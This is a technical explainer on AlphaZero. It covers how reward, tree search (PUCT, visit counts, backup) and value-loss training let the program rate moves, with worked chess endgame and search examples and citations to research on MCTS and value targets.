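# How AlphaZero learns the value of actions from reward, and what this implies for an agent's goals

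## Rules, rewards, values and policies

AlphaZero is a computer program that learned to play chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go by playing against itself. DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company based in London, built it and presented it in December 2017 in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues). DeepMind gave the program the rules of each game and very little else. It had no games by human players and no book of openings, and it was not told that a queen is worth more than a pawn. It started by playing random moves. After nine hours and 44 million games against itself, the chess version was stronger than Stockfish, which had won the leading computer chess championship in 2016. A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and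 colleagues) reported a longer match of 1,000 games, in which AlphaZero beat Stockfish 155 times, lost 6 times and drew the rest.

During training, AlphaZero's only feedback on its play was the result of each game, with no ratings of individual moves. Yet the trained program rates some moves far above others, usually with good reason. How it learns to do this is fairly well understood. What this implies about the goals of a trained agent is much less settled, and AlphaZero is one of the disputed examples.

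Answering both questions requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (here, the program) learns by acting and receiving numerical feedback. The agent's *environment* is everything it acts on, which for AlphaZero is the game and the opponent.

### Positions, moves and results

The *state*, written s, is the situation at one moment. In chess, it includes more than where the pieces stand. Two identical boards can differ in whether White may still castle, how often the same position has already occurred (a third occurrence makes a draw), and how many moves have passed without a capture or a pawn move (fifty make a draw). Plaat (2020) notes in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, that rules against repetition need memory, so the board alone does not determine what can happen next. AlphaZero's state therefore includes these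 counts and rights along with the pieces.

An *action*, written a, is a legal move. A typical chess position offers about 35 of them.

*Reward*, written r, is the number the environment returns after each move. In AlphaZero it is 0 until the game ends, then +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Chess is a zero-sum game, so Black's reward is always the negative of White's. The *outcome*, z, is the final result from the perspective of the player to move in a given position. If White wins, z is +1 for every position in which it was White's turn and −1 for every position in which it was Black's. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) set out this framework for AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, and AlphaZero inherited it.

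### Values, and why the sign flips

A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability, written p(a|s), to each legal move a in a position s. A policy need not be good. Choosing among the legal moves at random is a policy, and it is roughly the one AlphaZero started with.

The *value* of a state is the outcome to expect if both sides choose their moves by a given policy until the game ends:

V(s) = E[ z | state s, both sides play by p ]

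The E stands for the average result over many games. Suppose the same policy plays both sides from the same position a hundred times, and the player to move wins 60 games, draws 30 and loses 10. The value is then (60 − 10)/100, or +0.5. A value of zero can mean that the position is always drawn, or that each side wins half the time.

The *action value* Q(s, a) is the outcome to expect after one particular move a, with the policy taking over from there. Write f(s, a) for the position that the move leads to. Then:

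Q(s, a) = −V(f(s, a))

V(s) = the sum, over all legal moves, of p(a|s) × Q(s, a)

The minus sign is there because the players alternate. After White moves, it is Black's turn, so the value of the new position measures Black's prospects. Whatever is good for Black is bad for White by the same amount, so White reverses the sign to get the value of the move. A program looking ten moves ahead reverses it ten times. Tasks with one agent, such as a maze, need no reversal.

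A small endgame shows the arithmetic. White has a king on g6 and a queen on f1, Black has only a king on h8, and White is to move. Queen to f8 is checkmate. Queen to f7 is stalemate, a draw, because Black is not in check but has no legal move. After queen to e1, the game goes on. A mediocre policy might play the mate 50% of the time, the stalemate 20% and queen to e1 30%. If it then wins 80% of the games that continue after queen to e1 and draws the rest, that move leaves Black to move in a position worth −0.8 to Black, so its Q is +0.8. The mate has a Q of +1 and the stalemate 0. The value of the starting position is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.74.

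A perfect player would get +1 from the same position. A position's value therefore depends on the policy used to play on from it, and it changes for the same position when the policy improves.

With perfect play the idle queen move is also worth +1, since Black's only reply is king to g8 and then queen to e8 is mate. This scoring does not favour a quick mate over a slow one. Many reinforcement learning systems shrink, or discount, rewards that come later, but Plaat's formulation of chess and Go does not.

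Perfect play has its own value function, which Silver and colleagues define in their AlphaGo paper by working backwards from the end of the game:

V*(s) = z if the game is over in s; otherwise the largest value of −V*(f(s, a)) over all legal moves a

Anyone can work this out by hand for the queen endgame, but nobody can for chess from the opening position. With roughly 35 possible moves at each turn and 80 turns in a game, there are about 35⁸⁰ lines of play, a number with 124 digits, so AlphaZero has to rely on estimates.

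### What the rules supply

AlphaZero has the rules as a piece of exact code that it can run at any time, on any position, including positions that exist only in its calculations. This code supplies four things:

- The legal moves. The network's output for chess covers 4,672 conceivable moves; the program sets the probability of every illegal one to zero and rescales the rest.
- The next position after any move, with no element of chance.
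- Whether the game is over, by checkmate, stalemate, repetition or the fifty-move rule.
- The score, if it is over.

In reinforcement learning, a *model* is whatever lets an agent work out the result of an action without taking it. AlphaZero's model is perfect because DeepMind supplied the rules of the game. An agent without the rules would have to learn an approximate model from experience, and that model's errors would affect its planning. Even a perfect model of chess determines only the position that follows each of Black's possible replies, not which reply Black will choose. AlphaZero uses the same network for both sides, so it relies on its own judgement to anticipate Black's choice.

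The rules of chess contain no advice on how to play well. AlphaZero also used none of the chess knowledge built into the 2016 version of Stockfish, which had terms, largely written and tuned by people, for material, pawn structure, king safety, the pair of bishops and many other features, as well as a book of openings and tables of solved endgames.

The 2017 preprint lists a few things DeepMind added beyond the rules. The network's input and output have the grid shape of the board, the amount of random exploration depends on how many legal moves a typical position has, and any chess or shogi game that ran past a maximum length counted as a draw. The length limit is not a rule of chess, and it fixes the reward for some of the games, so AlphaZero trained on chess with a scoring rule that DeepMind added.

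### One result for dozens of moves

A chess game lasts around 80 moves, counting both sides, but produces only one number as a reward. Suppose White gives away a knight on move 12, Black gives away a queen on move 30, and White wins. White's reward of +1 applies equally to all its moves, including the one that lost the knight. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve praise or blame for a later reward, and a single game doesn't provide enough information to solve it.

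Averaging results over many games can partly identify which moves were bad. For example, White loses more often than it wins from positions where it is a knight down, and with enough games this shows in the averages. A good estimate of V works better because it evaluates positions in the middle of the game, long before any reward arrives. If a player's estimated prospects drop from +0.3 to −0.4 across one move, that move was probably the mistake. But the estimates must themselves be learned, and the only outside evidence about them is the same sparse set of game results.

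### AlphaZero in outline

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search and learns by playing against itself. The network is a large function with adjustable numerical settings, called weights. Given a position, it produces a probability for each move, the *prior* P, and a single number v, an estimate of the outcome z. Before each move, the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates continuations (800 per move during training), uses P and v to decide where to look, and counts how often it passes through each move. In *self-play*, the program chooses moves for both sides this way until the game ends. Training then adjusts the weights to bring v closer to the actual result and the priors closer to the search's counts, and the program plays further games with the updated network.

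The methods behind AlphaZero go back to the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel's checkers program improved by playing against a copy of itself. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon used a neural network and self-play to reach the level of the best human backgammon players. AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from human games and then from self-play. AlphaGo Zero skipped the human games, started from random play and beat that earlier version 100 games to 0 (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). AlphaZero uses the same method without the features specific to Go.

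### Where reward enters

Reward gets into this process in two places.

One is inside the search. When a simulated line of play reaches checkmate, stalemate or any other end of the game, the program uses the true score from the rules instead of the network's estimate. In the queen endgame above, the program would find queen to f8 even if the network had random weights, because one simulation that tries the move returns a real +1. But simulations from the opening position almost never reach the end of a game, so nearly every number in the search is an estimate.

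The reward also appears in the record of a finished game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the scheme for AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, and AlphaZero kept it. For each position, the program stores the state, the search's probabilities for the moves, and z, the final reward with its sign set for the player to move. Every position in the game therefore gets the same result, with the sign alternating. Training compares the network's estimates with these values of z.

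To save computing time, AlphaGo Zero resigned self-play games when its search's value fell below a threshold. The results of those games therefore depended on the program's own evaluation rather than a finished board. Silver and colleagues chose the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations were in games the program could have won, and they checked this by playing a tenth of the games to the end without resigning.

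Reward enters nowhere else. DeepMind gave no bonus for captures, checks or control of the centre, and the network never receives reward as an input. For chess, the input consists of 119 board-sized grids. These encode the positions of both sides' pieces over the last eight moves, with repetition counts, as well as the colour to play, the number of moves so far, the castling rights and the count of moves without progress. No grid holds a score, a past result or a running total. During training, the outcome of each game serves as a target for updating the network's weights.

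After training, the results of games no longer change AlphaZero's network. In the match against Stockfish, the search could still reach a checkmate and use its true score, but anything the network had learned about winning was already in its weights before the match began.

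## How tree search puts a value on each move

AlphaZero runs simulations from the current position, each of which follows one possible continuation a little further than before. It then chooses a move based on how many simulations went through each one. It could also play without searching, by running the network once on the current position and choosing the move with the highest prior.

### One simulation

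The search builds a tree whose root is the current position. Each legal move is a branch to a new position, which has branches of its own. For each move in the tree, the program stores four numbers: the prior P, the visit count N, the sum W of the values from simulations that passed through the move, and the average of those values, Q = W/N. N, W and Q are all 0 until a simulation tries the move.

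A simulation starts at the root and works its way down. In each position s, it takes the move a with the highest score Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here N(s) is the parent count, the number of simulations that have reached s, and c is a constant that DeepMind tuned. Q is higher for moves that have turned out well, and U is higher for moves with a high prior and few visits. Each visit to a move lowers its U, while a visit to any other move in the same position raises it slightly. Most choices therefore depend on the priors early in a search and on the averages later.

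The simulation stops when it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain, called a leaf. The program adds the leaf to the tree and runs the network on it once. The network returns a value v for the position and a prior for each legal move, which the program stores on the new branch for that move.

The program then carries v back up the path to the root, reversing its sign at every level. This step is called backup. Suppose White moves from the root, Black replies, and the network gives v = +0.3 to the resulting position, with White to move. Black's reply led somewhere good for White, so it receives −0.3, and White's move before it receives +0.3. Each move on the path adds its signed value to W and 1 to N, which updates the average:

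new Q = old Q + (signed value − old Q) / N

Every Q in the tree is calculated from the perspective of the player to move, so the same rule picks good moves for either side.

The selection rule, called PUCT, comes from the study of bandit problems, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of pulls between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might be better. In 2006, Kocsis and Szepesvári's *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* treated every position in a search tree as a separate bandit problem, with the moves as the machines. Their algorithm, UCT, had no priors. Rosin's *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context* later added a predictor that picks out promising machines before the first pull, and AlphaZero uses its network's policy as the predictor. PUCT's U grows with the square root of the parent count, while the standard bandit rule uses the square root of that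 count's logarithm. According to *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025), this was a heuristic choice that theorists justified only later.

### Five simulations by hand

In this example, White is to move and has three legal moves, A, B and C, to which the network gives priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The constant c is 1.5, and the parent count starts at 1 because the program has already evaluated the root once. If it started at 0, every U would be 0 and the first choice would be a tie. Each cell below shows Q + U for one move, and the last column gives the leaf's value from White's side.

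| Simulation | Parent count | A | B | C | Chosen | Leaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 0.90 = 0.90 | 0 + 0.45 = 0.45 | 0 + 0.15 = 0.15 | A | +0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.10 + 0.64 = 0.74 | 0 + 0.64 = 0.64 | 0 + 0.21 = 0.21 | A | −0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.20 + 0.52 = 0.32 | 0 + 0.78 = 0.78 | 0 + 0.26 = 0.26 | B | +0.4 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.20 + 0.60 = 0.40 | 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85 | 0 + 0.30 = 0.30 | B | +0.3 |
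| 5 | 5 | −0.20 + 0.67 = 0.47 | 0.35 + 0.34 = 0.69 | 0 + 0.34 = 0.34 | B | +0.4 |

The first simulation chooses A because it has the highest prior. Black moves next, and the network gives the position v = −0.1 for Black, so A gets +0.1 for White. The second simulation chooses A again and continues to a reply by Black, after which the network gives v = −0.5 for White. A's average drops to (0.1 − 0.5)/2 = −0.2, and B now has the highest score. The next three simulations choose B and return +0.4, +0.3 and +0.4, which average 0.37.

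The final visit counts are 2 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C. The network gave A twice the probability it gave B, but the search visited B more often because A looked worse once the search had considered a reply to it. If the averages for A and B stayed as they are, C would get its first visit on the fourteenth simulation.

### From visit counts to a move

When the simulations run out, the program turns the root's visit counts into probabilities:

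π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / (the sum of N(b)^(1/τ) over all legal moves b)

The number τ is called the temperature. With τ = 1, the probabilities are proportional to the counts, so the example gives 40% to A, 60% to B and nothing to C. With τ = 0.5, B rises to 69%. As τ approaches 0, all the probability goes to the most visited move, which is the one AlphaZero plays in matches. In training it samples moves in proportion to the counts, which gives more varied games.

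N is a safer basis for choosing a move than Q, even though Q is the estimate of how good the move is, because a high Q can rest on a single evaluation. If C got its first visit and the leaf returned +0.6, C would have the best average of the three moves based on one network estimate. A high visit count is harder to get by luck, because the move has to keep a high score while further simulations test it.

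This caution has a cost in short searches. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the visit shares approximate the solution of a well-defined problem: find the probabilities y that maximise

(the sum of y(a) × Q(a) over all moves) − λ × KL(P, y)

KL is a standard measure of how far y departs from the priors P. The weight λ is c√N/(K + N), for K legal moves and N visits in total, so it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. As a result, y stays close to the priors in a short search and depends mostly on Q in a long one. In the example, λ is 0.42 and the exact solution gives A 32%, B 60% and C 7%. The visit counts agree about B, but five visits cannot produce a share of 7%. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) interprets the exact solution as giving every move the same score.

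Grill and colleagues replaced the counts with the exact solution and got better results than the original algorithm on Atari video games and simulated control tasks. The advantage was clearest with few simulations, because discovering a strong move changes Q at once, while the counts take many more visits to reflect it. The result also let theorists interpret this kind of search as a step that improves a policy. According to *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), they could not do so before, even though AlphaZero had used search that way.

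### True results and learned guesses

When a simulation reaches a finished game, the search backs up the result given by the rules in the same way as any other value. That result is certain, so every simulation that reaches the same checkmate backs up the same number. If a move at the root gives mate, its Q is +1 after one visit, no other move can have a higher average, and almost all the remaining simulations go through it.

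At a leaf where the game has not ended, no true result is available, because there are far too many possible continuations to examine. Earlier Monte Carlo programs finished the game from the leaf with fast, crude moves and used the outcome, which was a real result but came from a badly played game. AlphaGo combined such playouts with a value network. AlphaGo Zero dropped the playouts, as did AlphaZero, which therefore relies entirely on v, the estimate its network has learned to make by training on finished games. Despite the name "Monte Carlo", AlphaZero's chess search involves almost no chance once the network's weights are fixed.

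In most positions, then, the values at the root are averages of the network's estimates for later positions. These averages should be more accurate than its estimate for the current position, mainly because later positions are often easier to judge. For example, the network's estimate may not reflect that Black's next move traps a knight, but once the knight has been captured, the missing piece is visible on the board.

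### Averaging against minimax

Classical chess programs such as Stockfish instead combined evaluations by *minimax* search, which gives each position the value of the best move available to the player whose turn it is. A move by White therefore has the value of the position after Black's strongest reply, and Black's other replies don't affect it. Alpha-beta pruning speeds up the search by skipping branches that provably cannot affect the result.

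MCTS averages the results of its simulations, so its estimate of a refuted move falls only gradually. Suppose 50 simulations through a White move average +0.4, for a total of +20, and the next one finds a reply that checkmates White. The move is now worth −1, and minimax would give it that value immediately. In MCTS, the search starts choosing the mating reply for Black, and each simulation that reaches it adds −1 to the total. If White has another move with an average of +0.2, it takes nine of these simulations for the refuted move's average to fall below that.

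Averaging tends to cancel errors in the network's evaluations, while minimax carries the largest ones up to the root. Suppose Black has 30 replies of equal true value, and the network misjudges each by a random amount, typically 0.2. Minimax takes the reply that looks best for Black, which will probably be the one with the largest error in Black's favour, around 0.4. The average of all 30 errors would be only about 0.04. Silver and colleagues make this argument in their 2017 preprint to explain how AlphaZero could succeed with a search method that had previously produced weak chess programs. A neural network is a more powerful evaluator than Stockfish's weighted sum of features, but it may make strange mistakes.

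I find this plausible, though the preprint reports no experiment that isolates the effect, such as running AlphaZero's network inside an alpha-beta search. Averaging also cancels errors only if some are too high and others too low. If the network misevaluates some type of position, and every leaf below a move is of that type, the average has the same error. PUCT's average also gives more weight to moves with high evaluations, including mistakenly high ones, because the search visits those moves more often.

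One benefit of the uneven visits is that they bring the average closer to minimax as the search grows. The search visits a move worth d less than the best move until its U shrinks to about d, which takes roughly c × P × √N / d visits. Each of those visits lowers the total by d, so d cancels out, and the position's average falls short of its best move's value by about c/√N times the total prior on the inferior moves. With c = 1.5 and half the prior on inferior moves, the shortfall is about 0.03 after 800 visits and 0.15 after 25, a more typical number for a position deeper in the tree.

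### What perfect play would require

With unlimited simulations, the averages should converge to the values of perfect play. U grows without limit for any move that the search neglects, so every move with a prior above zero eventually gets visits. Chess games must end under the rules AlphaZero used, so simulations eventually reach finished games along every line, and the true results outweigh the network's early guesses. In this limit, the network's quality no longer matters and reward alone determines the choice of move, which is why the limit comes up in the dispute over whether AlphaZero has reward as its goal.

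Kocsis and Szepesvári stated that UCT's probability of choosing a wrong move at the root goes to zero as the simulations increase, but Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found the proof incomplete. It assumed that the averages settle faster than they probably do, because the payoffs at one position depend on choices that are still changing deeper in the tree. Shah, Xie and Xu proved convergence for a modified rule whose exploration bonus grows as a power of the parent count, and they noted that AlphaGo Zero's bonus has a similar form. They also showed that the search's error is a fraction of the error in the leaf evaluations, plus a term that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of simulations. Their proof covers a single decision-maker with discounted rewards, whereas chess as AlphaZero plays it has two players and no discount.

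Convergence does not predict how well a real search performs. When Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on artificial games lasting D turns with B moves per turn, it needed on the order of B^(D/2) simulations to find the right move reliably. For chess, with 35 moves per turn and 80 turns, that would be 35⁴⁰ simulations, a 62-digit number.

AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training, and each adds at most one position to the tree. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so 800 simulations cannot cover even the 35 × 35 = 1,225 ways to play one move by each side. Keeping the relevant part of the tree from one move to the next helps a little. In matches, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, or 3.6 million a minute. An exhaustive search at that rate would get only four turns deep in a minute (35⁴ is 1.5 million). AlphaZero searches much deeper along a few lines because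 it does not explore most of the others.

### How much the search adds

The clearest measurement of how much search adds comes from Go, where Silver and colleagues rated several programs on the Elo scale. On this scale, a 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its highest-prior move with no search. The full program, which used the same network and searched for five seconds per move, had a rating of 5,185. If the scale holds over a gap that large, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

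Even without search, the network's Elo rating of 3,055 was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that defeated the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 using a search spread over 176 graphics processors. Search contributed more than the 2,130-point difference, because the network had learned its priors from the results of earlier searches.

AlphaZero's chess match against Stockfish shows how selective its search is. Silver and colleagues reported that Stockfish searched 60 million positions a second, a thousand times as many as AlphaZero. AlphaZero still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and looked at about one ten-thousandth as many positions. In the preprint's tests, its strength also rose more with longer thinking than Stockfish's did. For one position from the match, Silver and colleagues published snapshots of the search after 100 simulations and at intervals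 up to a million. AlphaZero considered advancing its c-pawn but eventually advanced its d-pawn.

### Where the search fails

Because the search is selective, a good move with a very low prior may get no visits. With c = 1.5, an untried move's score reaches at most 42 × P by the 800th simulation. If another move keeps an average value above +0.3, a move with a prior below 0.7% will get no visits in those 800 simulations. The guarantee in Rosin's original analysis also weakens as the predictor gives less weight to the best option. During training, DeepMind mixed random noise into the priors at the root, but not deeper in the tree, so that any root move might be tried.

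Starting untested moves at Q = 0 gives some protection against overlooking the right move. When all of a player's tested moves have negative averages, an untested move scores higher, and the search soon tries it. The search is therefore broader for a losing player than for a winning one. But a first visit yields only one network estimate, and if that is also wrong, the search may drop the right move again.

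AlphaGo's only loss to Lee Sedol may have involved errors in both the prior and the value estimate. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports that Lee's 78th move in the fourth game surprised the program. Demis Hassabis, who led the AlphaGo team, said that AlphaGo then made a mistake on move 79, when its value network still gave it about a 70% chance of winning, and that this estimate fell sharply only at move 87. A post in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* adds, from memory of an interview, that AlphaGo had given Lee's move a probability below 1 in 10,000. That is weak evidence of an error in the prior. The evidence of a value error is much better, because AlphaGo's estimate stayed high for several moves after Lee's move.

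Longer searches don't always fix this. Igo Hatsuyoron 120 is a famous, difficult Go problem with very unusual shapes. David Wu, who created the open-source Go program KataGo, wrote in Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* that all earlier programs, including those that followed AlphaZero, almost completely failed on it. They missed many of the key moves, although they were superhuman in ordinary games. The website *Igo Hatsuyôron 120* reports a probable solution from February 2022, a line of 205 moves that ends with White one point ahead. KataGo found this line in less than four months of training, and seven more months did not change it, though the site warns that a crucial move may still be missing.

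Traps are a separate difficulty for MCTS. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (2010), Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman studied "shallow traps", positions where a natural-looking move allows the opponent a short forced win. They found these throughout chess, even in grandmaster games, but rarely in Go. Minimax finds a short forced win because it checks every reply to a fixed depth, whereas UCT can miss one because it spreads its visits unevenly and averages their results. This helps explain why plain MCTS did well in Go years before it did in chess. AlphaZero's search is less likely to miss such a win only if its network gives the refuting reply a high prior.

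Traps can also be deep. In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024), both at Google DeepMind, analysed a single-player puzzle with 20 steps and two options at each. The player can leave at once for a reward of 0.95, one step later for 0.90, and so on down to 0, while a player who never leaves gets 1 at the end. The exit reward falls with each step, so averaging keeps steering the search back towards the early exits. They calculated that AlphaZero's selection rule would need more than 10^200 simulations to reach the best reward, whereas trying every sequence in turn would take about a million steps.

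Their calculation assumes that the program has no useful network, so both options have a prior of one half and Q is the average of the rewards found. They also note that a program could escape the bound by never visiting a finished line twice. Real positions are seldom this misleading, and a good prior changes the result. If the network gave continuing a prior of 99% at every step, the same rule would go straight to the end in about 20 simulations.

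## How game results train the value estimate

A new network has random weights, so its value v is at first arbitrary, and averaging such values in a search does not make them informative. Training makes v informative by comparing it with the results of finished games.

Each position from a finished game carries the label z, the result for the player to move there. Training draws positions at random from recent games and changes the network's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which grows as the network's outputs move away from their targets. For one position, Silver and colleagues define it as

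loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term of the loss is the squared gap between the game's result and the value estimate, and it is the only term that contains the result. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities p towards the search's visit shares π. The third penalises large weights θ, which discourages the network from memorising its training positions.

### Why the best estimate is the average result

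Suppose ten games pass through the same position, and the player to move wins 6, draws 3 and loses 1. The network gives the position the same v each time, so the squared errors add up to

6(1 − v)² + 3(0 − v)² + 1(−1 − v)²

The slope of this expression is 20v − 10, which is zero at v = 0.5, the average result (6 − 1)/10. For any mixture of results, the average squared error is smallest when v equals the average result. This is because the error equals the variance of the results plus the squared distance between v and their mean, and only the distance depends on v.

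No value estimate can remove the first part. In the example, the average squared error is still 0.45 at v = 0.5, the best possible estimate. A network that has learned every average perfectly therefore still has a sizeable value loss as long as its games remain unpredictable.

The average result is the best value for v because the loss function squares the error. If it used the absolute difference between z and v, the best v would be the median result, which is +1 here, and the estimate would not reflect the draws or the lost game. The earlier AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, since its games had no draws. AlphaZero's v is an expected outcome, so a draw counts as halfway between a win and a loss.

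Training reaches the average through many small corrections. Take a position with v = 0.2 from a game that the player to move lost, so z = −1. The slope of (z − v)² with respect to v is −2(z − v), or 2.4. With a step size of 0.05, the correction is

new v = 0.2 − 0.05 × 2.4 = 0.08

A win would have raised v from 0.2 to 0.28 instead. At v = 0.5, each win in the ten-game example raises the estimate by 0.05, each draw lowers it by 0.05, and the loss lowers it by 0.15. The six wins add 0.30 and the three draws and one loss subtract 0.30, so the estimate stays at 0.5 on average, though it still changes after each game. Smaller steps make these changes smaller, and Silver and colleagues cut the step size for the network's weights three times during training, from 0.2 to 0.0002.

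A real network uses the same weights to compute v for every position, rather than storing a separate v for each. A training step on a lost game therefore also lowers v in positions that the network processes in a similar way. Training depends on this because, on average, each position was used about once at most. AlphaZero's chess training used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, about 2.9 billion in all, while its 44 million games of about 80 turns contain some 3.5 billion. Outside the opening, the training data does not contain ten games through the same position, so v is in effect an average over positions that the network treats as alike.

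### One result, many moves

Suppose White plays 40 good moves, gives away the queen on move 41 and loses. Every position with White to move is now labelled −1, including those in which White was winning, and those positions get the largest corrections. If v was 0.6 just before the blunder, the step above lowers it by 0.16, to 0.44. If v was already −0.8 on White's next turn, it drops by only 0.02. Taken alone, this game mostly lowers the network's estimates for positions that were good for White.

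Other games correct this. White usually wins from positions like the one before the blunder, and those wins push v back up, while positions without the queen keep producing losses. AlphaZero's value training solves the credit assignment problem this way. No step identifies the mistake, but White's average result from positions before it becomes higher than the average from positions after it.

Detecting a small mistake takes many games. The results in the ten-game example have a standard deviation of 0.67. If two moves lead to positions whose true averages differ by 0.1, it takes about 360 games from each position before the gap is twice its typical sampling error. A larger mistake, such as losing a queen, takes far fewer games to detect.

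The 80 positions of a single game speed up value learning less than their number suggests, because they all carry the same result. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) points out that a self-play game gives the policy a new target at every position but gives the value only one independent target. The paper's variant, Go-Exploit, starts many games from positions saved earlier in training, so games are shorter and more of them finish. In Go on a 9×9 board, it completed about twice as many games per training step as standard AlphaZero. At the end of training, its average squared value error was between 0.21 and 0.24, depending on the version, compared with 0.29 for AlphaZero, and it won 64% to 67% of games against AlphaZero. But Go-Exploit also trained on a wider range of positions, and the paper did not separate that effect from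 the effect of having more results.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes two ways KataGo had already addressed the same shortage. KataGo searched fully on only a quarter of the turns at first and quickly on the rest, which produced more finished games for the same amount of computation. Its network was also trained to predict the final score and which side would own each point on the board, as well as the winner. If White loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't identify which part of the board was responsible, but the ownership predictions have a large error in that corner and small errors elsewhere.

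Wu tested each technique by removing it from a two-day training run. Without the ownership and score targets, KataGo's rating after the same amount of computation was 1,139 instead of 1,329, and reaching that lower rating took about 1.65 times as much training. This was the largest effect among the six components he removed. These targets only give the network more to predict, whereas rewarding a program for points would change what the program tries to achieve.

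### Results between players of the current strength

The value estimate v approaches the average result of the games the program actually plays. If the training games came from the mediocre player in the queen endgame, the correct value for the network to learn would be 0.74, even though a perfect player always wins from that position.

Early in AlphaZero's training both sides move almost at random and seldom manage to force checkmate, so an extra queen is worth much less than it is between strong players. As the program improves, v has to change with it. The original AlphaGo's values also depended on who was playing. In 2016 Silver and colleagues trained its value network to predict who would win when one particular version of its policy network played against itself.

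Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, compared game results with the results that best play would produce. They trained an AlphaZero-style program on Connect Four, in which two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and try to line up four, and checked its self-play games with a perfect solver. In 814 positions, the player to move was certain to lose against best play, but won 117 times (14%) because the opponent failed to exploit the advantage. AlphaZero's labelling rule would mark all 117 positions +1.

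Self-play also differs from match play because the added noise and the sampling of moves lead AlphaZero to make moves in training that it would never choose in a match. A position that requires precise play therefore gets a lower average result than the program would achieve when playing its best. For positions unlike any in the training games, v is not based on an average of actual results.

### Training towards another estimate

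Training can use the search's own value for each position, the average of its simulations, as the target instead of the final result. In reinforcement learning, training an estimate towards a later estimate is called bootstrapping. In the earlier example of a position with v = 0.2 in a lost game, the result pulls v down to 0.08. If the search had valued that position at +0.5, training towards the search value would instead pull v up to 0.23. If the loss came from a blunder 30 moves later, the search value is the better target.

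Bootstrapping reduces noise because a target no longer depends on everything that happens in the rest of the game, but it also lets errors in the estimates into the targets. At the start of training, when v is random, a bootstrapped target contains real information only if the search reaches a finished game. Information about results must then spread backwards from the ends of games, and mistaken estimates can spread the same way. Targets taken from real results don't have this problem, because the rules of the game determine the result.

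Chess programs used bootstrapping long before AlphaZero, according to Silver and colleagues. KnightCap trained its evaluation on the values returned by its own alpha-beta search. It reached human master level, but it started from piece values set by hand and practised against a strong computer. Meep updated its evaluation at every position in the search tree. It started from random weights, learned by self-play, and beat international masters in 13 of 15 games.

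*Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero* (Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers, 2021) compares four value targets for AlphaZero. It focuses mainly on the bias from exploratory moves, which doesn't fade with more training. The table gives the paper's assessment.

| Target | What v moves towards | Bias from exploration | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AlphaZero | The result of the self-play game | High | High |
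| Soft-Z | The search's average value for the position | Highest of the three search targets | Lowest of the three |
| A0C | The search's average value after its most visited move | Medium | Medium |
| A0GB | The value at the end of the search's most visited line | Lowest of the three | Highest of the three |

"Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero: a new greedy backup" proposes AlphaZero with greedy backups (A0GB). A0GB follows the most visited move at each step to the end of the search tree, then uses the network's value estimate there, or the true result if the game is over. This path contains no random moves, but its last steps are based on very few simulations, which makes the value target noisy.

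The first test of the four targets used a corridor eight squares long, with one agent and a table in place of a neural network. Leaving the corridor on one side gave a reward of 0, leaving on the other gave −1, and walking to the far end gave 0.1, so the best policy is to walk straight ahead. After 40,000 attempts, with 100 simulations per move, only the agent trained with A0GB preferred to walk ahead on every square. Agents using the other targets had learned lower values for the corridor because they sometimes left it by accident while exploring. During training, the agent using the original target visited state 7 14 times, while the A0GB agent visited it 540 times.

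In two real games, Connect Four and Breakthrough (a race to get a pawn to the far side of the board), the search targets soft-Z, A0C and A0GB all learned faster than the original target and ended up stronger, but the gap between them nearly disappeared. Willemsen and colleagues suggest that noise may matter more than exploration bias at this scale, where limited computing power keeps the program far from perfect play. That fits the results, since soft-Z has the most exploration bias of the three and still did about as well as the others.

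*Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) uses a middle option, the n-step target, in its version of AlphaZero. This target adds up the real rewards over the next n moves, then adds an estimate of the rewards after that. In chess, nearly every reward before the end of the game is 0, so the target amounts to the estimate n moves later, with its sign flipped if that estimate is from the opponent's point of view.

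### Learning values without tree search

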